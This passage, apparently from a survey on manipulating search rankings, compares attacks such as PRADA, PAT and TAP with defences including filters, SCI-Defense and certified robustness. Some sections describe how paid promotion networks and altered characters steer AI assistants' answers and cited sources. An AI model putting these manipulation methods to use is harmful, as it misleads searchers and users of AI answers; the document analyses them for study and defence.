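| PAT | 996–1,000 | 80.1% | 0.1% | up 79.6 places |
| CRAFT | 996–1,000 | 100.0% | 22.2% | up 940.5 places |

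PAT succeeded on nearly half of the pages from the middle of the list, yet the average page ended up lower than it began. The success rate doesn't measure how far the others fell. PRADA had a higher success rate on pages from the bottom of the list than on those from the middle, but none of the bottom pages reached the top 50. CRAFT's 100% success rate includes many pages that users would not see, since fewer than a quarter reached the top ten.

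The measure also doesn't show how difficulty varies with a document's starting position. When Wu and colleagues broke down PRADA's results this way, the success rate was lowest, at 84.5%, for documents that started between 11th and 20th. A few places would matter most for these documents, because they are just short of the first page of results.

Another flaw in the success rate is that, on a live engine, it would count pages that rose by chance. In the laboratory, an unedited page never moves, so any rise must come from the attack. With noisy ranks, 31% of unedited pages would also "succeed" in the model above. A live test would therefore need a comparison group of similar pages left unedited, and the attack's effect would be the difference between the two groups' success rates.

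### What happens when competitors can respond?

Ranking competitions are closer to live search, because several authors edit their documents between rounds and see only the resulting order. Goren and colleagues ran one for each of 15 queries. Each ranked list had five documents of up to 150 words: two by students, two from an earlier contest, and one edited by a program. The students could see all five documents and their order, but not the scores or how the ranker worked.

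The program replaces one sentence in its document with a sentence from a document that ranks higher. It chooses both sentences using a model trained on past contests to favour replacements that raise the rank and still read naturally.

After one round, the program's average rank had improved from 3.133 to 2.667, while the students' had worsened from 3.2 to 3.4. Without the edits, the program's documents would have fallen to an average of 3.399, so editing gained them about 0.73 places in a list of five. Of the edited documents, 93% were judged to be of good quality. Fifteen queries are too few for a significance test, as the researchers point out, but a larger test on the older contest data also favoured the program.

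Comparing the program's edits with unedited documents changes which of these two tests shows the larger gain. Relative to the unedited documents, the program's edits gained 0.58 places on the old data and 0.73 in the live contest. Without that comparison, the gains were 0.87 and 0.47, because the unedited documents rose in the first test and fell in the second.

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o past rankings, either as pairs of documents with the winner marked or as whole lists, and asked it to improve a document without changing it much. They measured the results by scaled promotion, which is the number of places a document gained divided by the most it could have gained. Moving from fourth to second scores 2/3. A fall is divided by the largest possible fall and counts as negative.

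| What GPT-4o saw | Data from an old contest | Live contest |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of documents | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Whole lists | 0.341 | 0.050 |

The gains were much smaller in the live contest, probably in part because the students could react to GPT-4o's edits, which authors in the old data could not. But the live contest also had different queries and covered three rounds instead of one. Prompt selection probably contributed too. The researchers tried 192 prompts, at five settings for how much the output varies, and reported two that did especially well on the old data. Some of that success would have been luck, which doesn't carry over to a new contest.

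GPT-4o still did better than the students, who scored 0.029 and −0.013 in the same two sets of live contests. In *RLRF* (2025), LLMs trained on feedback from the ranker consistently beat LLMs that were only prompted, again in controlled competitions.

Competitors can respond by copying whatever is winning. *CSP* (2025), which describes a simulator for ranking contests, traces the finding that they do this to the earliest controlled competitions among students. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports it for people, for LLMs, and for contests between the two. Web pages are public, so if added phrases lift an attacker's page above its competitors, their owners can copy those phrases, and the advantage may last only until the next crawl.

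The competitions suggest that rank positions alone can guide useful edits, even over a handful of rounds. But promoting a page is much easier in them than on the web, because every edit enters the ranking by the next round, all the documents are always visible, and links and clicks play no part. The edits were also meant to be legitimate, so the competitions don't test whether an attacker could get misleading text past a search engine.

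### Tests on Google and Bing

Boucher and colleagues manipulated live search engines through text, using a method that avoids most of the difficulties above. Two words can look the same on screen but be stored as different sequences of characters, for instance when one contains a letter from another alphabet. An engine that doesn't recognise the two as equivalent treats them as different words.

Their site had an ordinary version of each article and seven versions with altered characters. They searched only within this site, through the engines' official interfaces. Google usually matched two of the seven kinds of alteration to ordinary searches, and Bing apparently matched none. Pages with the other alterations were mostly missing from the results of ordinary searches, but many came up when the search contained the same altered characters.

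A propagandist could use this by writing a drug's name with altered characters in a social media post. Anyone who copied the name into a search engine would see the propagandist's pages ranked high because hardly any other page contains that string, so the attacker doesn't need to test edits against the ranking. People who type the name themselves see the normal results. Boucher and colleagues assume that their attacker can't push a page above similar pages by others, which is what PRADA tries to do.

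They also showed that altering characters in a question changes which sources Bing's and Google's chatbots cite. Those tests left the web pages unchanged, so the search engines didn't have to index any altered pages.

### Paid promotion in AI answers

The best-documented recent case of manipulation involved AI answers. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast featured a company that sells generative engine optimization (GEO), which means getting clients mentioned by AI assistants. Within days, the company had gotten major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. New text can evidently reach some systems quickly, but even if each attempt took three days, PRADA's 50 checks would take five months.

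Tang and colleagues studied how such a business works at scale. They ordered two articles about an invented company from a GEO vendor, then followed the names of other clients from account to account. They found 1,985 accounts on three platforms with 466,357 articles that appear to be paid promotion. The typical account on Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles can't have been aimed at regular readers. More and more of the articles were rankings such as "top ten anti-wrinkle creams", with titles that match what a shopper might ask.

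The researchers then put such questions to nine AI assistants from China and the United States. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that could still be retrieved. Counting every page that names the client in question raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In the 14-question test, answers named the network's client 52% of the time, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category.

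These figures don't show that the articles caused the mentions. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers when at least one cited page named it, and in 15% otherwise, but a well-known brand is more likely to appear in both cited pages and answers. Clients who bought more articles weren't named more often. The share of answers naming the client was at least 79% in five categories and at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Tang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

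The network's method looks more like mass production than the careful search in the attack papers. Its most common title pattern appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Someone who publishes this much doesn't need to know which article moved up or why, as long as some of them get into the answer. Publishing many articles also avoids the slow cycle of editing a page and waiting for it to be crawled again, because they can all be crawled in the same period.

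Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When asked to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs, and Google's Gemini repeated it too. Google's AI Overviews named an established competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

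## Which defences make rank feedback less useful?

Hiding relevance scores slows an attacker's search but doesn't stop it, as PRADA and TAP show. An operator who hides scores can also make the ranks less informative, but this only hinders attackers who check them. Attacks such as EMPRA don't need to check ranks, so the operator has to detect the edited text or make the ranking withstand it.

### Shorter lists and fewer requests

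An engine can make rank feedback less useful by showing only the top ten results. Suppose an attacker uses PRADA on a page in 60th place. Unless a single word swap lifts the page 50 places into view, the rank check shows no improvement and PRADA undoes the swap. Few users would miss the hidden results, but honest publishers outside the top ten would also be unable to see their ranks.

Request limits work best against attackers who need training data. PAT trained its surrogate on 6,980 ranked lists, which would take 70 days to collect at 100 requests a day. But someone editing a single page needs only one search per version. QAIR needed 33 probes on average on Bing, and a limit below that would also affect ordinary shoppers. An attacker who knows the limit can plan for it. In the Order Attack tests, NES lost only about a quarter of its gain when its query budget was cut to a tenth.

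Image attacks are also conspicuous. Unlike an ordinary shopper, an attacker using NES sends 50 copies of a photo at each step, differing only by slight noise. A service could compare the vector of each uploaded photo with those of recent uploads and stop answering after several near matches. It would have to tolerate innocent repeats, such as many people uploading the same product picture, and store data about users' photos for longer. Little published evidence seems to exist on how well this works for ranking, whether or not the attacker expects it. An attacker who does expect it could vary the photos more, but in the Order Attack larger changes tended to push the chosen products out of view.

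In attacks that edit a document, the probe queries look normal, because a search for "how to descale a kettle" is the same whoever sends it. But the page changes in an unusual way. PRADA probably undoes most of its word swaps, so a crawler that visited after every change would see about 35 words change and then change back.

### Google's patent on rank transitions

A Google patent, *Ranking documents*, describes how to provoke and detect such reversals. Google first filed it in 2005, and Search Engine Journal says it was approved in 2012. The patent uses "rank" for a number such as 0.6, which is closer to a relevance score than to a place in the list.

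Suppose spam would raise a page's rank value from 0.6 to 0.66. Normally the engine would apply the new value immediately, but with a rank transition function it first assigns a series of temporary values. One such function raises the value gradually, like a weight on a damped spring, and takes about 70 days in the patent's example. Another lowers the value for about 20 days before letting it rise to 0.66. The engine can pick a function at random, and can add noise to the rank of a page it suspects.

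The engine then monitors how the page's owner reacts. An owner who sees no effect may add more keywords, and one who sees a drop may undo the changes. If edits repeatedly follow the artificial rank changes, the engine treats this as a sign of manipulation and lowers the page's rank.

A temporary drop would hurt PRADA more than random noise would. The page would fall after a helpful word swap, so PRADA would restore the old word. If the function also worked in reverse, the page would rise at first after a harmful swap, and PRADA would keep the new word. An attacker who knew about the function could wait for the rank to settle, but 50 checks at 70 days each would take almost ten years. If every page dropped at first, the attacker could treat a drop as a sign that the swap had helped, which is a reason to choose the function at random. An attack that needs no rank checks would still work, but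 its finished text would take longer to rise.

The method would also hurt honest publishers. Someone who corrects an outdated medical page might see it fall for three weeks and restore the old version, which the engine treats as suspicious. Meanwhile, searchers would get a worse order than the engine could have provided.

The patent doesn't show that Google uses the method. Competitors' edits and ordinary updates can cause similar delays and drops, so Search Engine Journal's claim that every SEO professional has experienced the method isn't proof either. The patent also reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch spammers, including those who expect it.

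### How much would random movement slow an attacker?

An operator could instead move pages up or down at random. Let $\delta$ be the number of places an edit really gains and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one rank reading. At the usual statistical thresholds, the attacker needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

readings of each version of the page. The earlier example of natural ranking noise had $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. Now let the operator also shift the page by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 places, with equal probability. This adds 2 to $\sigma^2$, for a total of 2.5.

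| True gain | Readings per version, natural noise | Readings per version, with random shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 8 | 40 |
| 2 places | 2 | 10 |
| 5 places | 1 | 2 |
| 10 places | 1 | 1 |

With the shifts in rank, PRADA's 50 swaps would take about 2,000 days instead of 400, at one reading a day. But the shifts would hardly affect *Attack-in-the-Chain*, whose gains are much larger. Shifts large enough to hide a ten-place gain would leave the results of little use.

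The engine can draw one random shift for each version of a page. Repeating a search then gives the same error, and even an attacker who knows the rule gets a new draw only after another crawl. If the engine instead drew a new shift for every search, the attacker could reduce the error by averaging 40 searches in an afternoon. A shift that never changed for a page would affect every version equally and cancel out when the attacker compared them.

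Small shifts near the top of the list can lose a page many of its visitors. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites click rates of 36.4% for the first result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. If the best page spent one day in five in second place, its average click rate would drop from 36.4% to 31.6%, a loss of 13% of its visitors. The operator could avoid this by shifting only pages below the first ten, which would still confuse an attacker trying to raise a page from 60th place.

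Some randomness might make rankings fairer. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by Diaz and colleagues that a fixed order gives too much exposure to pages that are only slightly more relevant than their competitors. Sampling the order at random, with more relevant pages more likely to rank high, would spread exposure more evenly.

### Filters for edited text

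Spam detectors built for keyword stuffing miss most synonym swaps. Wu and colleagues tested one on documents altered by PRADA and on documents stuffed with repeated query terms. At its strictest threshold, it flagged 19.2% of the PRADA documents and 99.4% of the stuffed ones. At its most lenient, it flagged 7.1% of the PRADA documents and 81.0% of the stuffed ones. These rates cover only attacked documents, so they don't measure how many legitimate pages each threshold would flag. PRADA wasn't tuned to evade the detector, and probably does so because it replaces words with synonyms instead of adding query terms.

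Nimase and colleagues tested two newer filters and measured how much of each attack's gain remained. One looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", and flags 6% of unedited descriptions. The other is an LLM judge that estimates the probability that a description contains text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set its threshold so that it also flags 6% of unedited descriptions. The table gives the average normalised rank gain after the filter replaces each flagged edit with the original text.

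| Attack | No filter | LLM judge | Keyword filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama-8B writing | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen-14B writing | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
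| StealthRank (gradients) | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

Using both filters works best because they catch different texts. But together they flag 10% of honest descriptions, about one per ten-item list, and TAP with Qwen still keeps 46% of its gain.

The judge looks better when measured without a threshold. Given one of TAP's Qwen-written texts and one unedited description, both chosen at random, it scores the edited one higher 88% of the time, but at the 6% threshold it flags only 22% of those edited texts. Thresholds also may not carry over between catalogues. One set to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four datasets flagged 43% of those in the fifth. A perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text, helps only against the gradient attacks, because the fluent edits are on average more predictable than the originals.

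None of the attacks in this test was designed to get past the judge. TAP had instructions to avoid promotional words, but 44% of the texts it wrote with Llama contained at least one.

### SCI-Defense

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look for persuasion. An LLM judge scores each product listing or web page from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, comparisons with competitors, and a guided story that ends in a recommendation. The overall score is a weighted average of the five or, if it is larger,

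$$0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65),$$

where $m$ is the highest of the five and must be at least 0.65. The system flags a text at 0.55 or above and moves it to the bottom of the list. If the strongest device scores 0.7, the formula gives 0.53 and the text passes, while a device at 0.8 gives 0.59 and a flag. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts from CORE, an attack that rewrites a text for up to five rounds, or until its target ranks first. The defence caught 89.6% of the texts written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and flagged 1.2% of legitimate texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved a target into the top three. On web pages alone, it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews, perhaps because arguments for an informational page sound less like a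 sales pitch.

Shorter texts with other approaches were often harder to catch. Yu and colleagues tried each of these on 120 products:

| Text added to the listing | Detected | Improved the target's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 100% | 19% |
| Fake social proof | 100% | 21% |
| Extra specifications | 31% | 19% |
| Gentle mix of persuasion | 26% | 22% |
| Search-term stuffing | 25% | 37% |
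| Long list of possible uses | 1% | 18% |

The most effective of these, search-term stuffing, got past the defence three times out of four.

SCI-Defense harms honest sellers less than paraphrasing every listing before ranking. In a smaller test, it pushed 0.6% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 4.0% for paraphrasing. But its false-positive rate is 1.2%, so if flags are independent, about 11% of ten-item lists would contain at least one wrongly flagged item. It also needs an LLM call for every item. The system is already in use at TopCited.ai, one of the paper's listed affiliations.

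The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. Yu and colleagues tried shortened and gentler texts as a partial substitute for testing an attacker who did, and left a full test to future work. Without the defence, the shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5–19% of cases. With the defence at its normal threshold, they still did so in 15–19%.

Demoting flagged items also gives the attacker feedback. CORE and TAP tuned their texts against rankers without a filter. If TAP ran against a ranker that sent flagged items to the bottom, its search would discard those texts and keep the ones that passed, even if the attacker didn't know the filter existed. The published detection rates may overstate how well filters detect texts from an attacker who can keep probing the protected system. An operator could reduce this feedback by delaying the demotion, but manipulated items would then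 stay in place for longer.

### Do people notice?

Rezk and colleagues tested whether people would spot a manipulated result while auditing a search engine. In three workshops, 21 participants searched a copy of Wikipedia for "Tylenol". The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and snippet of a biography of Helen Keaney, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. They showed only five results to make the biography easier to spot.

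Participants accepted the ranking as genuine until the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely. They had earlier compared the same neural ranker with a cruder keyword-based one, and the neural ranker's better results seem to have made them less critical. The sample was small and recruited on a university campus, so it can't provide a general detection rate. By contrast, PRADA's human raters nearly always noticed repeated query terms when asked to judge each document. People may recognise crude manipulation when judging individual documents but miss it when reading a list of results.

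### Training rankers to withstand edits

In adversarial training, the operator trains the ranker on attacked pages with their correct relevance labels, so that it learns to ignore the edits. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) applies this to synonym swaps and aims for a better balance between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the operator didn't anticipate.

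If a ranker is certified robust for the top $K$ on a query, no allowed edit can move a page from below rank $K$ into the top $K$. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but only for the kinds of edit that the proof covers.

CertDR, the 2022 method by Wu and colleagues, covers synonym swaps. It scores many copies of a page, each with random words replaced by similar ones, and averages the results. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, many of the possible random replacements stay the same, so the average can rise only so far. Let $o_w$ be the smallest share of replacements that word $w$ has in common with any of its synonyms. The most the page's average score can rise is

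$$1 - \prod_w o_w.$$

If the attacker can change two words and each has an overlap of 0.9, the limit is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, so a gap of 0.25 between the tenth and eleventh pages is safe. With five such words, the limit is 0.41 and the same gap is too small. This probably explains why long documents are harder to certify.

With a BERT ranker, CertDR could guarantee that lower-ranked pages would stay out of the top ten for 9.5% of passage queries and 3.0% of document queries. On documents, it also lowered a standard measure of how high the first relevant result appears from 0.443 to 0.364, a drop of 18%. PRADA's success rate on documents fell from 96.7% to 40.0%, but the second figure counts only lists with the guarantee, where pages can still rise as long as they stay below the top ten. CertDR also takes its random word replacements from the attacker's own synonym table, which a real operator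 wouldn't have.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages over many copies of a passage, each with random words hidden, so it doesn't require knowing the attacker's synonyms. Suppose an attacker changes three words in a 58-word passage. If each copy shows only six words, 72% of copies will contain none of the altered words, compared with 2% if each copy shows 41. Hiding more words therefore weakens the attack, but it also hides more of an honest page.

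Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies the top ten for 58% of queries and loses almost no accuracy at 60% masking. This figure isn't directly comparable with CertDR's 9.5%, because CertDR lets the attacker replace every word with a synonym, while RobustMask limits how many words can change. The guarantee is also doubtful, because the printed proof multiplies by the probability of an individual mask one time too many, which makes the limit on the attacker's gain far too small. The method also estimates part of that limit from random samples, whereas a strict guarantee would assume the worst case. The 58% may therefore be too high.

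RobustMask's results against actual attacks don't depend on the proof. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in a top-ten test on a BERT ranker. (The paper labels these figures "defense success", but its discussion treats them as attack success.)

| Defence | Keyword stuffing | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial training, altered word vectors | 73.8% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
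| Adversarial training, PAT's texts | 57.1% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Training the ranker on PAT's texts barely helped against PAT, whose success rate fell from 29.3% to 26.8%. The percentages fit 41 or 42 cases per attack, so that drop is a single case. Another attack inserts natural-sounding phrases. Training on altered word vectors raised its success rate from 51.2% to 75.6%, or by about ten cases.

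These tests used existing attacks that changed no more than 5% of the text and were not adapted to masking. An attacker who expected masking could spread changes over more of the page, so that more of the masked copies contained some of them. RobustMask also needs more computation. Liu and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 masked copies per text, so re-ranking 100 candidates would take between 5,000 and 20,000 runs of the ranker instead of 100.
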